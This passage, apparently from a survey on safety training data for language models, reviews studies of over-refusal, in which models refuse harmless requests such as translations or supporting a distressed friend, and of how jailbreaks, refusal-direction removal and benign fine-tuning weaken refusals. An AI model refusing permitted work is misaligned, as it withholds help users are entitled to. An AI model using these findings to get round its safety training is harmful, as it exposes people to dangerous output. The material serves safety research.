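Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In a two-number example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4), so the part of the activation along $r$ is gone. Removing the best such direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) repeated the removal experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

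Later studies have found a more complicated mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, and some were almost at right angles to each other. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also describes changing the style of refusals without stopping them.

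Recognising harm also appears to be a separate step from refusing. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the middle layers detected harm in much the same way in every language tested. The change that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and in a nearly unrelated direction. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) has stopped it from refusing.

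If a model already recognizes harmful content, safety examples only need to connect that recognition to refusal. A result from Bianchi and colleagues supports this. A model they trained without safety data usually disagreed with hateful claims when asked its opinion, but wrote arguments for the same claims when told to. It had the relevant judgement but did not apply it to instructions. This would explain why a few hundred examples are enough, though none of these studies tracked the models' internal features during training.

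### The first words of an answer

Refusals also tend to start alike, with an apology or "I can't", and the opening largely determines what follows. Suppose a model starts its answers to harmful requests with an apology 2% of the time and otherwise complies. Raising that probability to 95% would turn most of its answers into refusals, because the model already tends to follow such an apology with a refusal. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that tuning changes token choices most near the start of an answer.

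*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters and a failed experiment that shows why the opening of a response matters. The team first tried DPO on an earlier version, using pairs of a good refusal and a harmful answer. By the training measure, the model learned to favour the refusal almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO compares two complete answers that already exist, whereas behaviour in use depends on which token the model generates first. SFT directly trains the model to produce that first token, and it produced refusals where DPO had failed.

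A small change that affects every answer is easy to over-apply. If a model sees alarming words mainly in requests that it has to refuse, it can predict an apology from those words alone. Reducing the general tendency to refuse doesn't solve the problem. In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, removing the shared direction reduced correct refusals more than over-refusals.

They also found no single direction in the model's activations specific to over-refusals. When the model wrongly refused to translate a sentence because of what the sentence said, its activations stayed close to those for other translation requests. The same was true of other tasks, such as judging sentiment. This evidence comes from one model and a handful of tasks, but it suggests that examples of harmless requests should cover many tasks as well as many alarming words.

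### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Contrastive benign examples, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, teach a model to tell the two apart. Suppose 400 training requests contain the word "kill" and 380 of them are harmful. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word is right 95% of the time. If the developer adds 380 harmless requests that also contain the word, the same rule is right only 49% of the time, and the model has to use the rest of the request.

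WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, applies this idea to both direct and disguised requests. Its 262,000 examples fall into four groups:

- **Direct harmful (50,050):** plain requests for harmful help, which GPT-4 wrote in 13 categories of risk. The answers are refusals by GPT-3.5.
- **Direct harmless (50,050):** requests that sound harmful or touch on sensitive topics, modelled on the types in XSTest, with helpful answers.
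- **Adversarial harmful (82,728):** the direct harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Each uses two to seven tactics found in real users' conversations, such as an invented research project, and keeps the original refusal as its answer.
- **Adversarial harmless (78,706):** requests with the same kinds of disguise but no harmful purpose, with helpful answers.

In the ablations, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples without refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The two adversarial tests come from WildJailbreak itself.

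| Safety data added | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, adversarial | Refusals, XSTest safe questions | Refusals, adversarial harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful groups only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both direct groups only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
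| Both adversarial groups only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Without harmless counterparts, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. It had learned to treat the jailbreak style itself as a reason to refuse. Adding the counterparts had a much smaller effect on direct requests, where refusals of safe XSTest questions fell only from 10.4% to 6.4%. The general examples probably already include many plain questions with alarming words, but few elaborate fictional set-ups with helpful answers. If so, harmless counterparts matter most where the rest of the mix has nothing similar.

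Training on direct requests did little to protect against disguised ones, and training on disguised requests only partly protected against direct ones. The adversarial results probably overstate the method's effectiveness because the researchers built the test requests the same way as the training data. On a separate set of human-written jailbreaks, the rate of harmful answers fell from 66.0% without safety data to 14.0% with all four groups.

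CoCoNot, another safety collection in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 mixes, covers more reasons for not complying. Its categories, as described by Joad and colleagues, include incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as a person. An apology is often the wrong response to these. For example, a model asked to summarise a missing attachment should ask for it. These refusals also seem to be partly separate from safety refusals inside the model. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the CoCoNot requests that did not concern safety.

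### OpenAI's safe completions

Contrastive examples still divide requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this division works badly for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, gave full electrical specifications for setting off a firework composition when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when asked more bluntly for the same information.

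Their alternative judges the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. It begins with SFT on examples made as follows:

1. Software adds the written safety policy to a request, along with an instruction to choose one of three responses. These are a direct answer, general help without practical details, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.
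2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer.
3. A second model, which also sees the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
4. The final example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy, so the trained model has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

Reinforcement learning follows, and most of the change from earlier practice is there. For each safety-related request, the reward is

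$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes offering a good alternative. With invented scores, detailed instructions for a crime might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, and a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives could get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while an outline with one detail too many might get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model therefore gains by being as useful as it can within the policy.

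Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion model's answers were safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Among safe answers to malicious requests, its answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a higher one to a refusal that offers safety advice or alternatives.

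Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new approach. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% after refusal training, and judged it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe answers were a third less common, and the model's mistakes tended to be less serious. However, malicious requests about illegal acts led to slightly more unsafe answers than with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mild.

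These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the SFT examples, because the two models also differed in their reinforcement learning.

### How much safety data to use

Bianchi and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to teach a model to refuse, but *WildTeaming at Scale* reports further gains with many more. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak items to 150,000 general examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 items to bring the combined rate of correct refusals and correct answers above 95%. The tests explain much of the difference, since Bianchi and colleagues used direct requests and WildJailbreak also covers disguised ones, which take many more examples to learn to recognise.

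Several studies from 2026 look at the proportions more closely. Menezes and colleagues trained versions of their Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive requests and varying amounts of general data. They tested each version on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

| General data in the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
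| 30% | 100% | not given |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Over-refusal fell from 11 of 34 requests to 2 of 34 as general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix, and this drop is probably real. The rise at 60% is only two requests, and the changes in safety are one or two requests out of 16. With one training run per mix, the study can't identify a best proportion, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. The total number of training examples also rose with the share of general data, from about 2,000 to about 4,500, so the share was not the only thing that changed.

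In larger tests, the final model, trained with 48% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version, trained with the same refusal examples but only 10.6% general data, had refused half of the harmless requests in the small test. Adding examples of helping people in a crisis also appeared to reduce over-refusal. Before that, the model had been refusing requests about supporting a friend in distress.

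Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, automated the search for a mix of three kinds of data: multi-turn attacks, harmless requests near the boundary, and instructions with checkable constraints. In each of five rounds, a language model used a breakdown of the previous model's failures to choose a new mix of a million tokens. Training started again from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B each round.

The first mix was 50% safety data and 30% harmless boundary requests. Training on it raised the safety score from 2.76 to 3.23 on a five-point scale, but lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 4.67 to 3.64. By the last round, the mix was 35% safety data and 45% harmless requests, and the model scored 4.67 for safety and 4.41 for answering harmless requests. Dou and Yang then compared the resulting model with one trained on a random mix of the same size. All the figures below are percentages.

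| Test | Original model | Random mix | Searched mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, X-Teaming | 76.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Successful attacks, Crescendo | 91.0 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 7.2 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Over-refusal, PHTest | 11.0 | 36.3 | 9.3 |
| IFEval | 74.7 | 47.3 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The searched mix avoided the damage that the random mix did to instruction following and to responses to harmless requests, but it was much less safe. Crescendo attacks, which unfold over several messages, still succeeded 63% of the time. A developer mainly concerned about attacks might therefore prefer the random mix.

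The last three rounds all used the same shares of the three datasets, yet the safety score fell from 4.46 to 3.97 and then rose to 4.67, so the proportions alone did not determine the result. Dou and Yang attribute the changes to the choice of examples within each dataset. Since each round was a single training run, chance could also account for some of the variation.

### Safety data in many languages

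Safety data are mostly in English, and refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested models on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no harmful answers to the English originals but gave them to 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English than in translation. Evidence from inside the models indicates that they recognise harm similarly across languages, which suggests that refusals are uneven because recognising harm does not reliably lead to refusal.

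Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into templates to produce training data in 44 languages. Software replaces the harmful words with labelled gaps, translates the rest and fills the gaps again. The same template can yield both a harmful request and a matching harmless one. In an invented example, the gap in "How do I get [item] past airport security?" could be filled with "a knife" or "a sandwich".

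They then trained models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless versions, and general data, and applied DPO afterwards. The table gives percentages for instruction-tuned models before this training, after SFT and after DPO. The first two columns of figures come from the multilingual HarmBench tests.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
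| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

SFT greatly reduced harmful answers in the three models that initially gave many, including in languages absent from the training data. Over-refusal rose in those three models despite the matched harmless examples, most sharply in Olmo. It fell in the model that had refused most. DPO on the tuned model's own answers then lowered over-refusal in all four.

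Some of this over-refusal may be justified. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful prompts but only 65% of those on harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened prompt still seemed harmful. A model trained on matched examples can learn the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts only as accurately as the examples are labeled.

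### The cost to other skills

These models' GSM8K scores fell by 7 to 16 points after SFT. This appears to contradict Bianchi and colleagues' flat benchmark results and the Tülu 3 removal test, where safety data barely affected other skills. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general data caused the drop. Their main comparison has no model trained on the general data alone, so it can't separate the effect of the safety examples from the effect of replacing the models' original instruction data with weaker data.

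Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer comparison in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They took models that had already been instruction-tuned and trained them on 4,000 jailbreaks paired with safe responses, in some cases adding 12,000 general examples. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

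| Further training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All parameters, safety and general data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Training on safety data alone made the model almost immune to the attacks but reduced its MMLU score to 9.3. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably refusing questions or failing to answer in the expected form. Mou and colleagues did find that it often refused harmless requests. Adding general data prevented most of the drop in MMLU score, but also most of the gain in safety. In this model, LoRA preserved both the safety gain and general performance. Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA confines the safety change to directions that interfere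 little with what the model already does.

LoRA doesn't always prevent a loss of capability. In the same experiments, Mistral 7B's MMLU score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 with LoRA, and Dou and Yang's random mix damaged instruction following even though they also used LoRA. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA too, which may be one reason their benchmark scores stayed flat. Mou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test for over-refusal.

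A large share of safety data doesn't necessarily harm a model's general abilities. WildJailbreak supplied 200,000 of the 500,000 training examples in its main experiment. The resulting model scored 74.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.9 for a model trained without safety data, and 6.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84. Half of the safety examples had helpful answers, and the other 300,000 training examples exercised general skills throughout training.

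The clearest losses occurred when developers trained an already capable model further on a narrow set of data, which also causes forgetting when the data is mathematics or code. The evidence for a general loss is weaker when safety examples are part of a broad mix from the start. Ettinger and colleagues' addition tests showed losses, but safety data made up as much as half of the training set.

Instruction following may be more vulnerable than other skills. After safety training, Menezes and colleagues' model fell from 27.8% to 22.2% on a Portuguese version of IFEval, while its scores on exams and text classification hardly changed. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 36 prompts, which would mean the model failed only two more prompts than before. Dou and Yang's random mix gives stronger evidence, since the IFEval score fell 27 points while the MMLU score rose slightly.

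## How harmless training examples weaken refusals

Training a chat model on harmless examples to improve other skills can weaken its refusals, just as safety training can damage those other skills. If a company takes a model that reliably declines harmful requests and trains it further on the company's own harmless questions and answers, the new model may help with requests that the original would have refused.

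### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They trained the models for one pass on ordinary datasets: Alpaca, Dolly (another open collection of instructions) and, for Llama 2 only, LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images). They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many received the most harmful rating.

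| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Refusals weakened unevenly across categories, and in every case the models refused requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning less often than other requests.

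Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models on 1,600 Alpaca examples, three times each with different seeds. In all 21 runs, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

### Forgetting

Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it. If a model forgets what makes a request harmful, its activations should no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues checked this in 138 further-trained versions of eight chat models. For each original model, they trained probes to tell the two kinds of request apart. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to the further-trained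 versions.

They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were, and how much of that separation survived:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{after}}}{d'_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within each kind. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the kinds of request as well as before.

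At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Median retention there was 0.38 in the versions whose refusals had clearly weakened and 0.87 in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

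So the weakened models still contained information about which requests were harmful. They may have lost the connection between detecting harm and refusing, which fits the earlier evidence that the two are separate steps. But a probe cannot show whether the model uses that information, and the shift before the answer could accompany weaker refusals without causing them. The probes also worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, where retention in the weakened models fell to 0.84 at the end of the request, still well above the 0.46 at the end of the template.

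### A habit of complying

Another possibility is that the model learns to do whatever it is told. Datasets like Alpaca consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so further training on them rewards helping and gives the model almost no examples of refusal.

The best support comes from Cao and colleagues' comparison of five datasets, in which they trained the seven models on each dataset using the same procedure. Refusals weakened by at least 10 points in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 with Dolly and 15 with Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. They weakened that much in only three runs with GSM8K's school mathematics problems, all on OLMo 2 13B, and in none with medical exam questions.

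Mathematics solutions contain no refusals either, so a lack of refusals can't be the whole cause. The habit of complying seems to depend on the kind of request in the training examples. "Write a plan for a party" has much the same form as a request for a plan to commit a crime, while a problem about the price of apples does not. A model could therefore learn from Alpaca to comply with open-ended instructions, but learn little from GSM8K about how to treat them.

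### Answer style and the opening of a refusal

The opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest is a refusal, so further training might weaken refusals just by making other openings more likely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment (2026)* reports that standard safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep (2024)* proposes defending against this with a training loss that limits changes to the probabilities of early tokens. The probe results are also consistent with this explanation, since the separation shrank at the position where the model computes its first answer token.

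If this explanation is right, the style of the training answers should matter even when their content stays the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* with Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models. They had another model rewrite the answers in three harmless datasets as structured lists, without changing the meaning. They also changed a medical dataset's instructions, which told the model to act as a medical professional. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers Llama 3 gave to 5,000 harmful questions and to another 5,000 strengthened with known attacks.

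| Further training data | Plain questions | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 |
| Medical | 15.3 | 95.8 |
| Medical, without the assigned role | 13.9 | 77.3 |
| Medical, answers as lists | 4.5 | 70.3 |
| Medical, both changes | 3.0 | 45.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7 | 57.3 |
| Science and mathematics, answers as lists | 1.5 | 32.2 |

Rewriting the answers prevented much of the damage in Llama 3. It usually helped Mistral and Qwen2 as well, though Qwen2 gave unsafe answers to plain questions slightly more often after training on rewritten code examples. Assigned roles had mixed effects, and in Mistral and Qwen2 they were sometimes associated with safer behaviour.

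The list format may not account for all of the improvement. A Llama 3.1 chat model rewrote the answers, so they were probably closer to what Llama 3 would have written itself, and models tend to forget less when they train on answers similar to their own.

Phrases such as "as an AI" had a larger effect in a dataset about Singapore, where thousands of answers contained them. After training on one version of this dataset, Llama 3 answered 3.1% of the plain harmful questions unsafely. When Li and colleagues removed the phrases from the training data, the rate was 39.3%. Refusals often use the same words, so training on the phrases may have preserved the model's habit of opening answers that way. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the phrases remind the model that it is a language model. They advise against adding many such phrases, because constant disclaimers make answers tedious.

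### Prompts in training and in use

Developers usually keep the same prompt in training and in use, because a mismatch can hurt performance. But Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that certain mismatches can protect refusals.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, either with a plain prompt or with one that also told the model to be safe. They then tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from categories where further training tends to weaken refusals most. All figures are percentages.

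| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 2.8 | 11.0 | 33.4 |
| With safety text | With safety text | 0.0 | 18.1 | 33.5 |
| Plain | With safety text | 0.0 | 1.1 | 30.0 |

Adding the safety text only after training preserved nearly all the refusals but lowered the mathematics score by about three points. Training with the safety text weakened refusals the most, perhaps because the model learned to comply when the text was present. This suggests that a habit of complying is tied partly to the prompt used in training.

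Using different prompts for training and testing does not by itself give this protection. When Lyu and colleagues trained with the plain prompt and tested with the Alpaca prompt, harmful answers rose from 4.8% to 20.5%.

### The disagreement over task-specific data

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model unsafe by training it on tasks with definite answers. They trained Llama 2 7B for one pass on each of seven datasets, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. None of the resulting models gave a harmful answer to any of 520 harmful instructions. On a second set of harmful questions, 14% to 18% of their answers were harmful, compared with 19% for the original model.

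In *DataRx* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven tasks: two kinds of mathematics, sentence completion, common sense, medical questions, programming and translation. They used the same learning rate as Eiras and colleagues and one ten times higher. Before this training, Llama gave harmful answers to 12.8% of DirectHarm4 requests, Qwen to 9.5% and Mistral to 65.5%.

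Mistral, initially the least safe of the three models, became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. The higher rate increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer could have reason to choose it without intending to weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier reassuring result to a low learning rate and a model with strong initial safety.

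The choice of test probably also explains part of the disagreement, because an easy test can miss a weakening of refusals that is clear on a harder one. Lyu and colleagues also tested their plain-prompt GSM8K model on the 520 instructions that Eiras and colleagues had used. Its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%, although its rate on DirectHarm4 had risen fourfold.

The results that Cao and colleagues published in November 2026 fit the *DataRx* explanation poorly. The researchers used the higher of the two learning rates, yet refusals stayed intact in seven of the eight models they trained on GSM8K. How safe a model was before training did not predict the outcome either. Ministral 8B answered 24.3% of harmful requests before training on GSM8K and between 21.9% and 25.0% afterward. OLMo 2 13B went from answering only 1.0% to between 24.3% and 35.8%.

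Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 examples per run, against about 7,000 to 10,000 in *DataRx*, and adjusted fewer parts of each model. They also used a different set of harmful requests. Any of these differences could explain why they found less damage. The studies show that task-specific data can weaken refusals by accident, but less reliably than open-ended instructions do. Developers need to test each new model on difficult requests, because they can't reliably predict its refusals from the dataset or the original model's safety record.

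### Mixing safety examples back in

Including safety examples in the further training only partly preserves refusals. Qi and colleagues took some of the examples that Bianchi and colleagues had used when first teaching models to refuse, added them to Alpaca, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The rate of harmful answers was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. These rates were all far above the 5.5% measured before the further training, and using more than 250 safety examples made little further difference.

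The effect of safety examples depends heavily on their source. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example, drawn at random from one of two public datasets, for every 100 task examples. Examples from Aegis reduced harmful answers, while examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than training on the task alone.

Some BeaverTails answers are bad examples. In one, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the reference answer goes along with the idea. The original Llama 3 refused this request, so training on the example would teach it to be less safe. Other examples add little because the model already refuses the request. To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues gave every harmful request in two training sets the same one-sentence refusal. Training on requests the model had previously answered unsafely protected all three models better than training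 on requests it had already refused.

Their selection method, also called DataRx, looks for examples that supply a refusal the model lacks:

1. The model reads 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers. At each layer, software averages the activations at the final token of each group, giving a refusal centre and a compliance centre.
2. For each candidate safety example, the original model writes its own answer to the request.
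3. The software scores both the dataset's reference answer and the model's own answer by how much closer their activations are to the refusal centre than to the compliance centre.
4. It subtracts the score of the model's own answer from that of the reference answer, and ranks the candidates by the difference.
5. Developers take the highest-ranked examples and mix them with the task data.

For a request and answer $d$, the refusal score at layer $l$ is

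$$s_l(d) = \cos(h_l(d), r_l) - \cos(h_l(d), c_l)$$

where $h_l(d)$ is the activation at the final token, $r_l$ and $c_l$ are the two centres, and the cosine measures how nearly two sets of activations point in the same direction. The ranking uses the average difference over all $L$ layers:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[s_l(d_{\text{reference}}) - s_l(d_{\text{own}})\right]$$

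In one example, a user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The reference refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer, which included harmful suggestions, scored −0.10. The difference gave the example a high priority of 0.24. The insect example had a priority of −0.27 because the model's own answer was a better refusal than the reference.

The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across the seven tasks and three safety tests, all at the higher learning rate. The balanced selection keeps only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across types of harm.

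| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

DataRx did best in every column, and task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points. But DataRx too considers only refusals of harmful requests, so its lead over random selection comes partly from that filter. For Llama 3 with BeaverTails, balanced refusals alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random selection. With Aegis, DataRx's remaining advantage was 1 to 3 points, which is small compared with the variation between seeds that Cao and colleagues measured, typically 5 points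 and as much as 26. For Llama 3 and Mistral, switching to random Aegis examples helped more than any method of selecting examples from BeaverTails. For Qwen2.5, random Aegis examples did slightly worse than DataRx with BeaverTails.

Developers can also rewrite the safety examples to match the task data, as Eiras and colleagues propose. For a multiple-choice task, another model would rewrite a harmful request and its refusal in multiple-choice format. In the *DataRx* comparison, rewriting randomly chosen BeaverTails examples this way cut Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 59.2% to 20.5%, about the same rate as with no safety examples.

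Safety examples added to the training data protect best against requests that resemble them. Lyu and colleagues nearly eliminated harmful answers on standard tests by adding safety examples similar in style to the test requests. They then wrote 100 requests that combined harmful content with GSM8K problems. The original model refused almost all of these, but after training on GSM8K it often complied, even when the training data included the safety examples. It complied considerably less often when they used a safety prompt only after training.

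Safety examples added at this stage can also bring back over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data mixed with GSM8K, the safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes increased harmful answers, possibly because the model had learned to refuse only a narrow range of requests.

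## Role-play examples

Role-play examples train a model to speak as a given character instead of as an assistant. Like a company's own questions and answers, they can weaken refusals even though most of them are harmless. But they also deliberately replace the model's usual manner, and their effect on refusals depends partly on which character the model plays.

A typical example has a profile, a scene and some dialogue. For the lighthouse keeper introduced earlier, the profile might describe a gruff man, and the scene might describe a visitor who has climbed the tower during a storm. The visitor asks whether the light ever fails, and the keeper growls that it has gone out once in thirty years. Only the keeper's lines count towards the loss.

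Such examples should teach the model the keeper's voice and the facts of his life, and train it to stay in character when the visitor changes the subject. The model also has to learn what the keeper can't know. If the visitor asks for help with a laptop, the keeper should be baffled, even though the model could easily answer.

### Scenes invented from a biography

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They used GPT-3.5 to list scenes that had probably taken place, based on passages from a character's profile, which was usually a Wikipedia page. They then used it to expand each scene into a script with dialogue and the character's thoughts. The training data for each character contained about 1,600 scenes, or 750,000 words.

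For each character, fewer than 100 of the scenes taught the model to show ignorance of things outside the character's world. In these scenes, someone keeps asking about such things, and the character responds with confusion. The Beethoven model trained without these scenes answered a question about writing a sorting program in Python, while the one trained with them replied as a Beethoven who said he didn't understand and asked for an explanation. The models also showed ignorance on new questions of this kind.

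GPT-3.5 then graded the models' answers in interviews. The trained models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models of the same size that were given only a description of the character, on every measure except sharing the character's values. Overall, they were comparable to ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes and helped write the questions, so high grades may partly reflect how closely a model matched the way GPT-3.5 portrays the character.

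The method also encourages made-up details, because a short biography can't supply enough real ones for 1,600 scenes. One published answer from the Beethoven model describes his mother working as a seamstress in Vienna to support him, but she died in Bonn five years before he moved to Vienna.

### Ordinary requests answered in character

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, built a larger dataset called RoleBench, with 95 English and five Chinese characters, mostly from film and television scripts. For one part, GPT-4 answered general instructions in each character's voice, using a description of the character, catchphrases and lines from the script. For example, when asked for the length of a list of three fruits, Hannibal Lecter replies "Three, my dear" and compliments the selection. For the other part, GPT-3.5 wrote questions and answers about the characters' lives.

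The researchers trained LLaMA 7B on the English data and ChatGLM2 6B on the Chinese data, using each part alone and both together. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

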